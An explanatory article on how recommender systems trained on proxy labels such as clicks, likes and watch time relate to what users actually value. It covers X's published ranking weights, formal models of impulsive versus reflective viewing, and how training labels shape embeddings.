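# Proxy targets in recommender training: how predicting engagement or survey answers shapes what the model learns

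## What a recommender predicts and what its designers want

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a very large collection to show a person next. Social networks use recommenders to fill their feeds, streaming services use them to suggest songs and films, and shops use them to suggest products. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually works without a query. People can't search for news when they don't yet know that anything has happened, as Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*. Modern recommenders descend from the collaborative filtering of the 1990s, and most still work by finding patterns across users, such as people who liked one item also liking another.

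To choose between items, a recommender needs a number it can compute for each one. The people who build a video feed would probably say they want viewers to be glad afterwards that they watched, but the logs don't record this. They record clicks, likes, watch time and occasional survey answers, so engineers train the system to predict some of those instead. The recorded quantity is the *proxy label*, and what the designers want is the *intended outcome*. An item can do well on the proxy label without producing the intended outcome, for example when people click on something and later wish they hadn't.

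Stray and colleagues observe that anyone who rejects engagement (clicks, likes and watching time) as a recommender's goal still has to name another one. They also note that a rule against promoting false news gives a news recommender no guidance on which true stories to pick.

### One video, from upload to screen

A large video platform holds many millions of videos, and running a large model over all of them each time someone opens the app would take far too long. Recommenders therefore work in stages. A fast, rough step called *retrieval* cuts the millions down to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates, and a slower, more accurate *ranking model* then scores only those.

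Retrieval commonly relies on *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent users and items inside the model. In a "two-tower" design, one network turns what the platform knows about the viewer into an embedding, and a second network does the same for each video. The system multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results to get a score, called the dot product. With only two numbers per list, a viewer at (0.9, 0.1) and the puncture video at (0.8, 0.2) would score 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. A make-up tutorial at (0.1, 0.9) would score 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so the system would retrieve the puncture video but not the tutorial.

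Real embeddings are longer, and training sets their values. Nobody decides that the first number will mean "likes repairing things", and any meaning the numbers have arose because it helped the model predict its labels.

The puncture video reaches the ranking model along with the other remaining videos. The model combines information about the viewer and the video and passes it through a stack of *shared layers*, which compute a single internal description, or representation. Several *prediction heads*, small final parts of the model, each turn this representation into one forecast. One head might predict the probability that the viewer will like the video, another that they will finish it, and another that they will comment on it.

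Training uses records of past showings. Each record holds a viewer, a video and what the viewer did, and for the like head the label is 1 if the viewer pressed like and 0 if not. The *loss* is a penalty for a wrong forecast. For a yes-or-no label *y* and a predicted probability *p*, the usual choice is

loss = −[ *y* · ln *p* + (1 − *y*) · ln(1 − *p*) ].

If the model predicted 0.8, the loss is about 0.22 if the viewer liked the video and about 1.61 if they didn't. Training adjusts every adjustable number in the model slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats this over a huge number of records. When a model has several heads, engineers add up their losses, often with a multiplier on each.

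Training uses the like head's error to adjust that head, the shared layers and, where the engineers train them together, the embeddings underneath. It uses the finish head's error in the same way. Every label therefore affects the common description, including the parts that other heads use, so replacing or adding a label can change that description.

### The ranking formula

The viewer needs one ordered list, and the heads supply several numbers per video. A *ranking formula* merges them, usually by giving each prediction a weight and adding up. Here is an invented one:

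score = 1 × P(like) + 0.5 × P(finish)

Let the puncture video compete with a clip of a cat falling off a shelf.

| Video | P(like) | P(finish) | Score, finish weighted 0.5 | Score, finish weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat clip | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Puncture repair | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

With the original weight on finishing, the cat video ranks first. Doubling that weight puts the puncture video first, and the order flips at a weight of two thirds. The change requires editing one number in a configuration file and leaves the four predictions and all the model's embeddings and layers unchanged.

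Li and Gao (2026), who rebuilt the ranking algorithm of the social network X for *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish between predicting what users will do, which is a forecasting task, and deciding how much weight each predicted action gets, which is a judgement by the platform. When the platform changes a weight, the ranking changes at first but the model's predictions do not. The new ranking then alters what people see, and the next round of training learns from their logged reactions. A new weight can therefore affect the model's representation indirectly, though only through the kinds of labels the model already trains on.

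*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes the core of a typical ranking algorithm as a weighted sum of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments around it. The paper followed a day-long workshop whose 18 participants included staff of seven large platforms. Platforms seem to choose the weights partly by guesswork. They would like to know which weights bring the most users back over the long run, but testing this takes many large, slow experiments, so a team can try only a small share of the possibilities. Past data give more precise estimates, but unobserved differences between users bias them, and the workshop found no consensus on the best practice.

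### X's feed in 2026

Most companies don't publish their formulas. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its own in several instalments, so its recommender is the easiest large one to describe.

The code that X released in 2025 shows which actions X predicted but not which ones it rewarded. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced a post through the code and found that each request began with about 1,700 candidates, which a ranking model with 15 heads then scored. The code also listed 30 ranking weights, but all of them had a default value of 0.0, and the real values were stored elsewhere.

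X (2026) described a newer design in notes to its code of May 2026. The system gathers recent posts by accounts the viewer follows and uses a two-tower search to find posts from everyone else. A ranking model called Phoenix then scores these candidates. Phoenix is a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, adapted from X's Grok language model. It takes in the viewer's history of likes, replies, shares and other engagement, and outputs a probability for each of 15 actions, including liking, replying, watching a video, muting the author and reporting the post. X said that it had removed every hand-designed feature and that the transformer instead learns what is relevant to each viewer from the engagement history. Engagement is therefore both the model's main evidence about the viewer and what it is trained to predict.

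X's new release in August 2026 added the parameters that weight the different signals, according to a TechCrunch story quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Social Media Today, citing an analysis by a Business Insider reporter, listed the weights: about 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for following the author, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. The negative weights were −31 for a block, −43 for "not interested", −59 for a mute and −234 for a report.

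*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, by an unnamed blogger who traced the code with the help of AI, explains that the weights in that list multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports a post already has. A claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which circulated after the list was misread, comes from dividing 234 by 0.5. If the model gives a one-in-a-thousand chance that the viewer will report a post, the post loses 0.234 points, about what it would gain from a 47% chance of a like.

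The same blogger notes that the weights also account for how common each action is, since a rare action needs a large multiplier to have a noticeable effect. This complicates Li and Gao's reading a little, because the gap between 0.5 and 234 partly reflects the company's view of what matters and partly corrects for scale. Li and Gao stress that, whatever the weights, adding the weighted predictions makes every predicted action exchangeable for every other at a fixed rate. At the August values, a 10% chance of a reply adds as much to a post's score as a certain like.

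After the sum, by the blogger's account, the system multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75 and lowers the scores of further posts by an author who already has one high in the list. When the blogger wrote, the model predicted about sixty things per post, far more than the 15 in the May notes. The system scores a few thousand candidate posts, keeps 50 and shows the viewer 35. It keeps more than it shows because safety checks remove some at the end.

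Platforms tend to change their ranking weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* remarked of Twitter's first release, in 2023. Li and Gao report that the reply weight was 13.5 in that release and 5.0 in August 2026. By December the like weight had moved from 0.5 to 0.708 and the "not interested" weight from about −43 to −55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, who reads each release with an AI model. Mick also found new labels for posts that fish for replies. A post with such a label is supposed to get no credit for the replies the model predicts, although he could not confirm that X had switched this on. Platforms can make changes like these without retraining anything. Outsiders have to take all of this partly on trust because, as Bekavac and Mayer warn, they cannot check that the published code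 is the code that runs.

### Six kinds of signal

Likes and replies are only part of what a platform can record. Cunningham and colleagues sort the measures that platforms use into six kinds.

*Retention* means that people choose to come back, and companies track it through figures such as the number of daily users. *Engagement* is any action a user takes on an item, including time spent watching it. A *quality score* rates the item itself and is the same for every user. It may measure how informative, toxic or spam-like a post is, and it may come from paid raters, a classifier or a simple rule. An *item-level survey* asks about one item, for instance whether a video was worth the viewer's time. A *user-level survey* asks about the platform as a whole or the person's general attitudes. *User controls* let people change what appears later, for instance by following or blocking an account or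 muting a word. Cunningham and colleagues also count reporting a post as a user control.

Facebook has offered "see more" and "see less" both as survey answers and as controls. For a survey, the platform normally picks at random whom to ask and what to ask about. Data from a control come only from users who choose to press it, and a few users press such buttons far more than the rest. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes the control version of "Show more" and "Show less", in which a click temporarily raises or lowers the ranking score of that post and others like it. The muting, blocking and reporting in X's formula are also controls by this classification, but X predicts them the same way it predicts a like. The 15 predictions X listed in May 2026 include no survey answer of either sort.

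Retention and user-level surveys provide information about a person rather than individual videos. If someone watches eighty videos today and returns tomorrow, the platform gets one data point about retention and can't tell from the log which videos brought them back. This partly explains why item-by-item prediction relies so heavily on engagement, even in companies whose managers care mostly about whether people return. Item-level surveys do provide information about individual videos, but platforms have few answers.

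### What "maximises engagement" can mean

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can have an objective. The common claim that a platform maximises engagement means something different at each level.

| Level | What it is | "The platform maximises engagement" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Topline objective | A goal for a team or the whole company, such as daily users or revenue | Managers judge the business by how much users click, share and watch |
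| Holdback objective | A team's goal over 6 to 12 months, measured against a holdout: users who did not get the new features | A team succeeds if its year's work raised engagement relative to that group |
| Launch objective | The figures that decide, usually after a test of one or two weeks, whether a change goes live | A change ships if engagement went up during the test |
| Value function objective | A term in the ranking formula, such as the predicted probability of a click | Posts rise in the feed when the model expects this viewer to act on them |

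A company might set retention as its topline goal and still rank by predicted clicks, because clicks are plentiful and arrive within seconds. It then has to measure whether ranking by clicks improves retention, and the answer can change. YouTube ranked for clicks until 2012, when it moved to a mixture of clicks and watch time. Cunningham and colleagues report that, by YouTube's account, clicks fell in the short run and retention rose in the long run. YouTube would presumably have rejected the change if it had relied on a two-week test with clicks as the launch objective. By 2019, YouTube's engineers had published a description of a system that also predicted viewers' survey answers and used those predictions in the ranking.

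### Where the proxy gets in

There are three places where a stand-in for the intended outcome can enter, and they differ in how deep they reach.

The label is one influence on what the model learns. Suppose the team in the puncture video example adds a head that predicts whether a viewer would call a video worth their time. Training on that head's error also updates the shared layers. If the answers carry information that likes and finishes don't, training can push the model to encode something about the video that didn't help its earlier predictions. Whether it does depends on how many answers there are and how heavily they are weighted in the total loss.

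Designers also choose how much weight each prediction gets when the system ranks items. A team may have had a survey head, which predicts survey answers, for years at a weight close to zero. Raising that weight can transform the feed overnight without changing the model's representation.

The launch metric, which teams use to choose which new models and formulas to keep, is easier to overlook because it appears in neither the model nor the formula. The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), on a new retrieval system that TikTok launched in two versions, is typical in reporting the benefit entirely as engagement. Across both launches, engagement with the kind of content the system was built to find rose by about 4.1%. Overall engagement did not change significantly with the first version and rose by 0.0111% with the second. These figures don't measure whether viewers were glad of what they got.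 A team that keeps only the changes that raise engagement will, over hundreds of launches, build a product optimized for engagement, and this could happen even if its models are trained partly on survey answers.

When a company announces that it now ranks for satisfaction, it may have introduced a new label, a new weight or a new test. Only a new label directly changes what a model learns to predict. The effect also depends on which model gets the label, because retrieval and ranking are often separate models with separate training. If retrieval still learns only from clicks, it may drop the puncture video before the ranking model, with its new survey head, can score it.

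## Formal models of the gap between behaviour and preference

A proxy label records what a person did. Someone has to infer the mental state behind that act before the label can guide a recommender towards what the person wanted. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that recommender builders mostly skip this step. They call a task an inversion problem when its designers care about a mental state but have data only on behaviour.

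### The pantry and the submarine

Their main example is an imaginary "smart pantry" that records what its owner eats and orders more of it. The pantry keeps milk in stock and orders samples, some of which the owner likes. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and had coped by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The bags empty quickly, so the pantry orders bigger ones, and then more of them. The owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to. Greed doesn't explain this outcome, because the manufacturer profits only if owners are happy enough in the long run to buy another pantry or recommend it to friends.

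The argument behind the example has four steps.

1. What people do depends on what they want and also on other things, such as habit, tiredness and what is within reach.
2. A model that predicts behaviour perfectly reproduces the effects of all these causes, so it predicts the regretted Doritos as accurately as the milk.
3. The record of behaviour doesn't show which cause produced which act. Separating them takes an assumption about how wants turn into acts.
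4. More records of the same kind therefore improve the predictions without revealing what people want.

Kleinberg and his co-authors compare this with sonar. A submarine commander knows only how long a pulse of sound takes to come back. Converting that time into a distance requires the speed of sound in water, which can be calculated using physics from the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. At 1,500 metres per second, an echo after two seconds means an object is 1,500 metres away. Without the speed, the commander could not work out the distance, however many echoes were recorded.

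Search engines have already solved a small inversion problem, inferring what people prefer from what they click. People click on results near the top of a page even when better ones are lower down, because they tend to stop reading early. Researchers measured this habit with eye-tracking, which let engineers correct for it when interpreting click data. The correction improved rankings without a full model of the searcher's state of mind.

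A ranking formula can trade off sixty predicted actions against one another, but the data still don't include the quantity its designers care about. Kleinberg and colleagues think that comparing behaviours can help. Clicking is more automatic than reading an article to the end, so content that gets many clicks but few complete readings is suspect. But even the most deliberate action in the log may be partly automatic, so estimating what a fully deliberate choice would look like still requires a model of the user.

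### Two selves in one viewer

Three of the same researchers had already written down such a model. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a person scrolling through a feed as two decision-makers, a fast impulsive self and a slower reflective one. The platform in the model wants only to make its users happy, so any harm it does comes from misreading its data. Four quantities describe the viewer's situation:

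- *p*, the "moreishness" of the content, is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item without deciding anything.
- *q*, the span, is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- *v*, the value, is what an item is worth on average to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- *W* is what the viewer's time would be worth elsewhere, per item.

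A session has two phases. While the reflective self wants more, each item brings a net gain of *v* − *W*, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that the viewer would like to leave but can do so only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one costs *W*. Adding up the two phases gives

expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

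expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*).

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. It foresees the second phase and stays away if the expected utility is negative.

The platform can observe the session length but not the utility. Here are two invented feeds, both with *v* = 3 and *W* = 1.

| Feed | *p* | *q* | Items the viewer wanted | Extra items | Session length | Utility |
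|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair videos | 0.50 | 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Cat clips | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Swapping *p* and *q* leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, including the average, so a platform cannot use session lengths to tell these feeds apart, however many sessions it logs.

Suppose the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else. With *q* at 0.5, a viewer watches 2 items and gains 4 if the content isn't moreish at all. At *p* = 0.75 the viewer watches 5 items and gains 1. At *p* = 0.8 the viewer watches 6 items and gains nothing, and beyond that point the viewer quits. The platform would see engagement rise steadily and then fall to zero. In the paper's model, when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero, because sessions keep getting longer until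 the point where the viewer quits.

Moreish content can also be good content. Suppose that value rises with moreishness as *v* = 3 + 2*p*. As *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, utility rises from 4 to 5 and the average session grows from 2 items to 3. Utility then falls, reaching zero at about *p* = 0.88, where sessions average 9.5 items. A team that started with dull content would be right to follow engagement for a while, but it couldn't tell from session lengths when to stop.

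Kleinberg and colleagues then prove a general result that if the content that maximises engagement is worse for the user than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value. The second case can occur without any impulsiveness. For example, people spend longer on a twelve-part course on mending a puncture than on a four-minute video that would have been enough.

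They also show when engagement is a good proxy. Suppose that no content has a moreishness above *a*, and that the value of every item lies within *b* of some typical value *v*₀. Maximising engagement then costs the user at most

2*b* × (session length with the best content) + *a*(*v*₀ + *b*)/(1 − *a*).

If *a* and *b* are both 0.1, the typical value is 3 and the best sessions are 4 items long, the loss is at most about 1.1 out of a utility of roughly 8. So whether a platform can trust engagement depends on the content it has available to show.

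The figure of exactly zero depends on the reflective self correctly predicting how long the user will stay. Someone who underestimates this would keep opening the app even though it leaves them worse off, so the real outcome could be worse than the model's. The model also leaves out habit, so past sessions don't change how tempting the next one is.

Other evidence could distinguish the two feeds. Inserting pauses gives the reflective self a chance to leave, so it should shorten sessions of cat clips much more than sessions of repair videos. A platform could also count how many people use the feed at all, since those with better alternatives will abandon a moreish feed first. Or it could ask people how long they had meant to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed. In the model, the difference gives the number of extra items they watched. Kleinberg and his co-authors advise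 against simply minimising this regretted use, because it is also zero for people who never open the app.

### Anchoring value to a complaint

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used Twitter data to infer what users value from their behaviour. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no variable *V* and estimated P(*V* = 1 | behaviours), the probability that a user valued an item given everything the user did with it. To do this they needed an *anchor*, a behaviour whose relation to value they fixed in advance. They chose the "See less often" option on Twitter's notifications and assumed that nobody uses it on a notification they value.

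An invented example shows how one button can be so informative. Suppose that people click on 10,000 notifications and press "See less often" on 30 of those. If they press it on one in every hundred unwanted notifications that they click, the 30 presses imply 3,000 unwanted notifications. The other 7,000 were valued, so a click signals value with a probability of 70%. In symbols,

P(*V* = 0 and behaviours) = P(press and behaviours) / P(press | *V* = 0 and behaviours).

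The log gives the numerator of the fraction but not the denominator, because it doesn't show how often people complain about what they don't want. To fill this gap, the method assumes that pressing the button carries information about value whatever else the user did, that it doesn't influence any other behaviour, and that once a user has pressed it, their earlier clicks add nothing further about value. The researchers also compared notifications sent at random with notifications chosen by an algorithm, and supposed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They describe this step as a rough heuristic. An algorithm tuned for clicks, for instance, would attract more clicks for reasons unrelated to value.

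The model was fitted to three days of interactions with Twitter's algorithmic notifications, covering millions of users. Without any behavioural data, the model gives each notification a 50% probability of being valued. The table shows how observing a single behaviour changes that probability.

| What the user did | Estimated probability that the user valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Opted out of notifications | 0 |
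| Clicked it in the notifications tab | 0.65 |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 0.69 |
| Watched the video | 0.77 |
| Replied | 0.93 |
| Favourited the tweet | 0.95 |
| Retweeted it | 0.96 |
| Stayed on the tweet for over 20 seconds | 0.99 |
| Quoted it | 1.00 |

The model also learned combinations that a weighted sum would miss. A long stretch of activity in the app raised the probability to 0.91 if the user had opened the notification from the home screen, compared with 0.64 if they had clicked it while already in the app.

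Two simpler versions failed. One treated all behaviours as independent once value was known, and it produced mostly negative probabilities, including −1.19 for a click. The other left out the fact that people often click on a notification before complaining about it, presumably to find out what it is. In that version, a click *lowered* the chance of value to 0.32. The invented example shows how a wrong complaint rate can produce such errors. If the model wrongly puts the rate at one in 200, the 30 presses imply 6,000 unwanted notifications out of 10,000. At one in 500, they imply 15,000, which is impossible.

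The sensible ordering in the table is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because Milli and colleagues used their expectations about the ordering to decide which version to keep. They recommend comparing the estimates with survey answers and watching whether users complain or leave once the estimates guide the ranking, but the paper reports neither check. The high figure for lingering is also a little worrying, because people may linger on a video they find hard to stop watching and feel no urge to press "See less often". With this anchor, the model can score any impulsive behaviour as valuable if it doesn't end in a complaint. The favourite button would have been no better as an anchor, since people also use it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation politely.

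A platform could train a prediction head on these estimates, or it could leave the model's representation unchanged and use the estimates only to combine the predictions it already has.

### Inferring value from return visits

People may scroll on impulse, but coming back a week later looks more like a decision. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, who work at Meta, try to infer what users value from the timing of their visits. They find the earlier model's visitor too simple, because that person either keeps coming or quits for good. In theirs, each session makes further visits more likely for a time, and the effect then fades. Statisticians call this a Hawkes process. For one user, the rate of visits at time *t* is

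rate(*t*) = *μ* + sum over past sessions of [ *a*₁*β*₁e^(−*β*₁*s*) + *a*₂*β*₂e^(−*β*₂*s*) ],

where *s* is the time since the session and *μ* is the rate at which the user would visit anyway. The number *a*₁ is how many extra visits the session's impulsive appeal triggers on average, and *a*₂ is how many its usefulness triggers. The numbers *β*₁ and *β*₂ set how fast the two effects fade.

Each user has two embeddings, one for moreishness and one for utility. To get *a*₁ and *a*₂, the model averages the embeddings of the items in a session and takes the dot product of that average with each user embedding. A fixed function then turns the results into numbers between 0 and 0.5. Once the system has learned the utility embedding, it can rank items using only that embedding.

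The model depends on the assumption that *β*₁ is larger than *β*₂, so that impulsive appeal fades faster than usefulness. The simulations mostly set them to 4 and 1. With those values, 2% of the impulsive effect and 37% of the useful effect remain after one unit of time, so a late return is evidence of usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under this assumption and given enough varied sessions, the visit times determine both user embeddings. More data therefore helps, because the difference in fading makes it possible to separate the two effects using visit times.

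The proof also requires that what a user sees doesn't depend on when they visited before. Real feeds update after every visit, so they seem to violate this condition. The mathematics also separates only a fast-fading effect from a slow-fading one. Calling the slow one "utility" is a separate assumption, because a compulsive habit that kept someone returning for months would count as utility too. The researchers say they don't model long-term addiction.

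The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data generated from the model itself. It could not recover the user embeddings when the two effects faded at the same rate. It worked well when the rates were far enough apart, but that experiment used about a million sessions from a single simulated user, which someone opening an app ten times a day would take some 280 years to produce. The researchers suggest pooling data from similar users. They also compared the method with ranking by engagement, which they treated as the sum of the two user embeddings. Their method reached the highest utility possible in the set-up, while engagement ranking reached roughly half of that even when impulse and utility were only mildly opposed.

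Training on return visits changes how the model represents users but not how it represents videos. According to a footnote, the method learns only the user embeddings from return visits and takes the item embeddings as given. Platforms would build the item embeddings from item attributes, audio-visual features and engagement signals. If these embeddings don't capture the difference between correct repair advice and advice that is confident but wrong, no user embedding can rank one above the other.

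### Comparing choices with ratings

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, use ratings as the second source of evidence. For a given user, each item has an enrichment *e*, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation *t*, which is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest

choice score = *c* × *e* + (1 − *c*) × *t*

and afterwards gives a rating that depends on

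feedback score = *f* × *e* + (1 − *f*) × *t*.

The crucial assumption is that *f* is larger than *c*, meaning that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. Temptation can still have some effect on ratings. Suppose *c* is 0.25 and *f* is 0.75, which are typical values in the paper's simulations. If a documentary has a choice score of 3.5 and a feedback score of 6.5, its enrichment must be 8 and its temptation 2. If *c* and *f* were equal, the two equations would be the same and the platform could not use the data to separate the two qualities. In practice the platform has to estimate *c* and *f* as well.

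Knowing the enrichment of every item would still not be enough. One of the researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as the first DVD of a Netflix subscription and returned it unwatched four months later. They finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do. Anwar and colleagues therefore maximise the enrichment that people consume, counting whatever they do when they turn a recommendation down:

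P(user picks the item) × *e* + P(user does something else) × average enrichment of the alternatives.

They prove that the best strategy is to recommend the item with the highest such score in each round, provided the platform knows everything except which alternative the user has at that moment. For example, a dull item may be the best recommendation for a student who is avoiding exam revision.

The simulations had 1,000 users, 250 items and 100 alternatives outside the platform. The proposed recommender outperformed every other recommender tested. When the platform's items were more enriching but less tempting than the alternatives, a recommender that learned from clicks served users better than one that learned from ratings. The rating-based system recommended enriching items, but users chose the outside alternatives instead. So a label closer to the intended outcome can produce a worse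 result if the ranking ignores whether users will choose the item.

A further test used data from the film site MovieLens, which has 32 million ratings. The data don't show which films people had been offered, so the researchers simulated the choices. They also assumed that the ratings reflect enrichment alone. They then fitted their model to the resulting data and used it as the simulated environment for comparing the recommenders. Their method won, which shows that it works if people behave as the model assumes, but not that people behave that way. The researchers limit their claims to services like Netflix and YouTube, where people choose what to watch, whereas on a social feed people take in almost every post they are shown.

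This method changes the model at a deeper level than the other two. It gives every user and item separate embeddings for enrichment and temptation, so ratings affect how the system represents the films themselves.

Designers can also discourage overuse without inferring users' preferences. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulated a recommender with one module rewarded when users accepted its suggestions and another rewarded when they stayed away. Training the modules separately reduced addictive patterns, but many simulated users eventually left altogether. Training both modules on every interaction kept more users in a balanced pattern. However, the designers decided beforehand what counted as too much use, and the system did not infer whether users would agree.

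### Which preference counts?

These models mostly define a person's preferences as those of the reflective self. The 2022 paper explicitly treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences or even be sure what the phrase means.

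A defender of behaviour can build on that concession. Economists have long treated choices as the best evidence of preference, partly because choosing one thing means giving up another. A viewer gives up forty minutes to watch cat clips, but can ask for more documentaries in a survey without giving up anything, and may be describing the person they would like to be. The 2023 paper itself also cites research showing that automatic responses can beat deliberate ones in predictable settings, given enough practice. A regular viewer may recognise within half a second that a video will cheer them up after work. On this view, a company that overrules such choices to serve a user's better self is imposing its own taste and presenting it as the user's.

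Behaviour can also be evidence of what people want on reflection. People buy small bags of Doritos, switch on break reminders and delete apps, giving up something they would otherwise have enjoyed. If actions reveal preferences, switching on reminders or deleting an app reveals a preference that conflicts with scrolling, and a model trained only on clicks never learns about it. Clicks also vary with circumstances that few people would call part of what they want, such as being in a hurry, which seemed to increase bias towards people's own group in a laboratory experiment. Clicking also takes little effort. If actions are better evidence of preference when they require effort or giving something up, return visits, payments and self-imposed limits deserve much more weight than likes.

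Anwar and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by arguing that every recommender has to serve one self or the other, so ranking by clicks is also a choice. They suggest letting people choose between their system and an engagement-based one at sign-up, and predict that everyone would choose theirs. That result would give their case only limited support, because the choice would be made by the self that plans, the same one that ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*. It would be stronger evidence if people still preferred the system after using it for a month.

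An engineer can see that session length is not enough without settling all of this. In the earlier example, the repair videos and the cat clips both produce five-item sessions. If each extra item, watched only because the viewer couldn't stop, is worth exactly as much as the viewer's time elsewhere, the utilities become 8 and 4 instead of 7 and 1, so the feeds still differ. The utilities are equal, at 10 each, only if the extra items are worth as much as the ones the viewer wanted. Under that assumption, engagement is enough to rank these two feeds. If the extra items are worth even slightly less, the engineer has to know how many there were, and the session log doesn't contain that number.

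## How the training label shapes embeddings

Training adjusts embeddings to predict the labels, so information that doesn't help predict them can be left out. Suppose correct repair videos and confidently wrong ones get clicks, full views and likes from the same kinds of viewers at the same rates. A model trained on those actions can give both the same embedding without increasing its loss. If it does, its predictions for both are identical, and a ranking formula that uses those predictions can't separate them.

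### Two traits and one dimension

Most information falls somewhere in between and helps a prediction a little. Suppose each item has a reflective value *q* and a temptation *t*, much like the enrichment and temptation in Anwar and colleagues' model. The two traits are independent, and each has variance 1. Engagement with an item is

engagement = 0.4*q* + 0.8*t* + noise.

Suppose also that the model can store only one number per item, *z* = *aq* + *bt*. A prediction head can multiply *z* by any factor to fit its label, so only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters, and we can set *a*² + *b*² = 1. The number *z* predicts engagement best when *a* and *b* are in the ratio 0.4 to 0.8, which gives the direction (0.447, 0.894).

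This number has a correlation of 0.447 with *q*. If the team later adds a head that predicts *q* from *z*, the head can explain at most 0.447², or 20%, of the variance in *q*. Collecting more survey answers for that head won't raise the limit, because *z* doesn't contain the rest of the information about *q*.

Now let the team train on both labels from the start, with a survey that measures *q* and a total loss of

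engagement loss + *w* × survey loss.

Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, worked out the best shared representation for linear models like this one, using squared error as the loss. Each label contributes a pattern, and the training weights determine how much each pattern counts in the sum. When the model has fewer dimensions than labels, it does best to keep the strongest directions of that sum. In the example the sum is the matrix

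| | *q* | *t* |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | 0.16 + *w* | 0.32 |
| *t* | 0.32 | 0.64 |

and the model's single dimension is the direction that this matrix stretches most, its leading eigenvector. The next table gives the result for several weights.

| Survey weight *w* | Direction (*a*, *b*) | Share of *q* a head can explain | Share of engagement's predictable part a head can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
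| 0 | (0.447, 0.894) | 20% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | (0.447, 0.894) | 20% | 100% |
| 0.1 | (0.49, 0.87) | 24% | almost 100% |
| 0.48 | (0.71, 0.71) | 50% | 90% |
| 1 | (0.90, 0.43) | 82% | 62% |

So a survey label can greatly change what the model stores, but only if it has a large weight. When space is limited, it also makes engagement predictions worse. At a weight of 1, the engagement head explains 38% less than it could have, and a team that launches only models with better engagement predictions would reject this one.

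### Fewer than one view in 10,000

A weight of 0.0001 may look absurdly small, but it is roughly what a survey gets if nobody intervenes. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, give figures for the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou. A questionnaire appears on about 0.5% of video views, and users respond to fewer than 2% of the questionnaires. Multiplying the two gives

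0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001,

so fewer than one view in 10,000 carries an answer, while every view produces a watch time. If engineers simply add up the losses over all records, the survey's relative weight is about the ratio of answers to views. In the two-trait example, that would turn the learned direction by about 0.003 of a degree. Li and colleagues describe the same problem in a full-sized model, where the answers often carry too little gradient weight to drive large changes in the parameters.

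Engineers can multiply the loss on each survey answer by 10,000, which brings the average weight back to about 1. But models learn from batches of records, and only about a third of batches of 4,096 views would contain any answers. A single answer would then push the model as hard as 10,000 ordinary records. Random errors largely cancel out across 10,000 watch times, but a mistaken tap on one survey answer would affect the model at full weight.

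Any particular video also gets few survey answers. At Kuaishou's rates, a video with 10,000 views would have less than one answer on average. The model therefore has to estimate most videos' survey scores from answers about similar videos, and it learns which videos are similar largely from engagement.

### What more dimensions change

Real embeddings have dozens or hundreds of dimensions. With just two, the model in the example could store both *q* and *t*, and the labels would no longer compete. Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models. If the shared representation has at least as many dimensions as there are labels, the model can make the same prediction for each label as a separate model would. The survey's weight then no longer affects the best solution, although training approaches that solution slowly if the weight is tiny.

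Spare dimensions don't fill up with reflective value by themselves, though. If engagement is the only label, the model needs only the one number 0.4*q* + 0.8*t*, and a second dimension wouldn't reduce its loss. Platforms usually train on many actions, which helps if the actions depend on the traits in different ways. Suppose likes follow 0.4*q* + 0.8*t* and finishing a video follows 0.8*q* + 0.4*t*. Then

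*q* = (2 × finishing − likes) / 1.2.

A platform could rank by *q* here without a survey by giving likes a negative weight in the ranking formula. A new weight is therefore enough only when the existing labels together already determine the intended outcome.

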